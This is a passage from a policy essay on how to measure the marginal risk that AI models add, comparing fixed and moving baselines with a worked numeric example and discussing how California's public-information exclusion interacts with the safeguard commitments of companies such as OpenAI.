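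Critics object that public facts can be more dangerous together than separately. When information is scattered, an attacker has to know what to look for and recognise what matters, which gives the public some protection. The online biology study compared novices with and without models and found a large difference, but checking whether each fact was online would probably have shown little added risk.

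This objection is strong against applying California's exclusion fact by fact, but weak against marginal risk as Kapoor and colleagues define it. If a model makes a novice more capable by combining public facts, that improvement is an added risk. Researchers will find it by comparing what people can do with and without the model, rather than by checking whether the model's sources are public.

### Fixed and moving baselines

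A harder dispute is whether the comparison should include earlier AI models. A fixed baseline compares a new model with the tools available at one point in time, such as 2021, while a moving baseline compares it with whatever people can already use when it comes out. Critics of moving baselines raise the "boiling frog" problem, in which a series of small steps can hide a large total change.

Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous project with the tools of 2021, and each new model multiplies the chance by 1.2. A regulator requires stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubles the chance.

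| Model | Chance of success | Compared with 2021 | Compared with the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 1.0% | | |
| First model | 1.2% | 1.2 times | |
| Fourth model | 2.1% | 2.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Tenth model | 6.2% | 6.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Eleventh model, no better than the tenth | 6.2% | 6.2 times | 1.0 times |

Every model from the fourth onwards needs stronger safeguards when compared with the 2021 baseline, but none does when compared with a moving baseline, even though the chance of success has risen sixfold.

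Defenders of the moving baseline can argue that blocking the eleventh model prevents almost nothing if the tenth is still freely available, even though a frozen baseline attributes a sixfold increase to the eleventh. A frozen baseline also counts improvements unrelated to AI as the model's contribution. If someone has published a much clearer textbook since 2021, a new chatbot that repeats it will look more helpful than the tools of 2021, even though a reader could now get the same help from the book.

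The reply is correct about the effect of blocking one model, but it becomes circular if every company relies on it. Two companies with equally capable models could each argue that their own safeguards are pointless because people can use the other's model. If both acted on that argument, neither model would have safeguards. OpenAI's condition would prevent this if both companies adopted it, because neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's. But if only OpenAI follows it, OpenAI can still lower its safeguards towards those of a careless competitor.

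Safeguards on one model are still useful when a rival model has none. Some people will not know about the other model or be able to run it, and others may give up after a refusal. The company can also monitor the people who keep using its model. The argument for weaker safeguards is strongest when the alternative is equally capable, easy to use and impossible to withdraw. A slightly worse model that takes technical skill to install does not meet those conditions.

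It therefore makes sense to use both baselines, as OpenAI and Google do. The fixed baseline shows whether AI has made an attack easier overall, and so whether the industry needs safeguards, while the moving one helps to estimate what a single company's safeguards can still prevent. But a company could use the second comparison to dismiss a risk found by the first, so any company that cites rivals' models in this way should have to publish its reasoning, as OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to do in some circumstances.

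California's exclusion combines the two approaches. It never counts foundation models as outside sources, but it has no cut-off date for other public information. As people publish more technical material, including chatbot answers, the exclusion may cover more of what models produce. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the law's definitions of frontier models and covered developers. This review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the exclusion.
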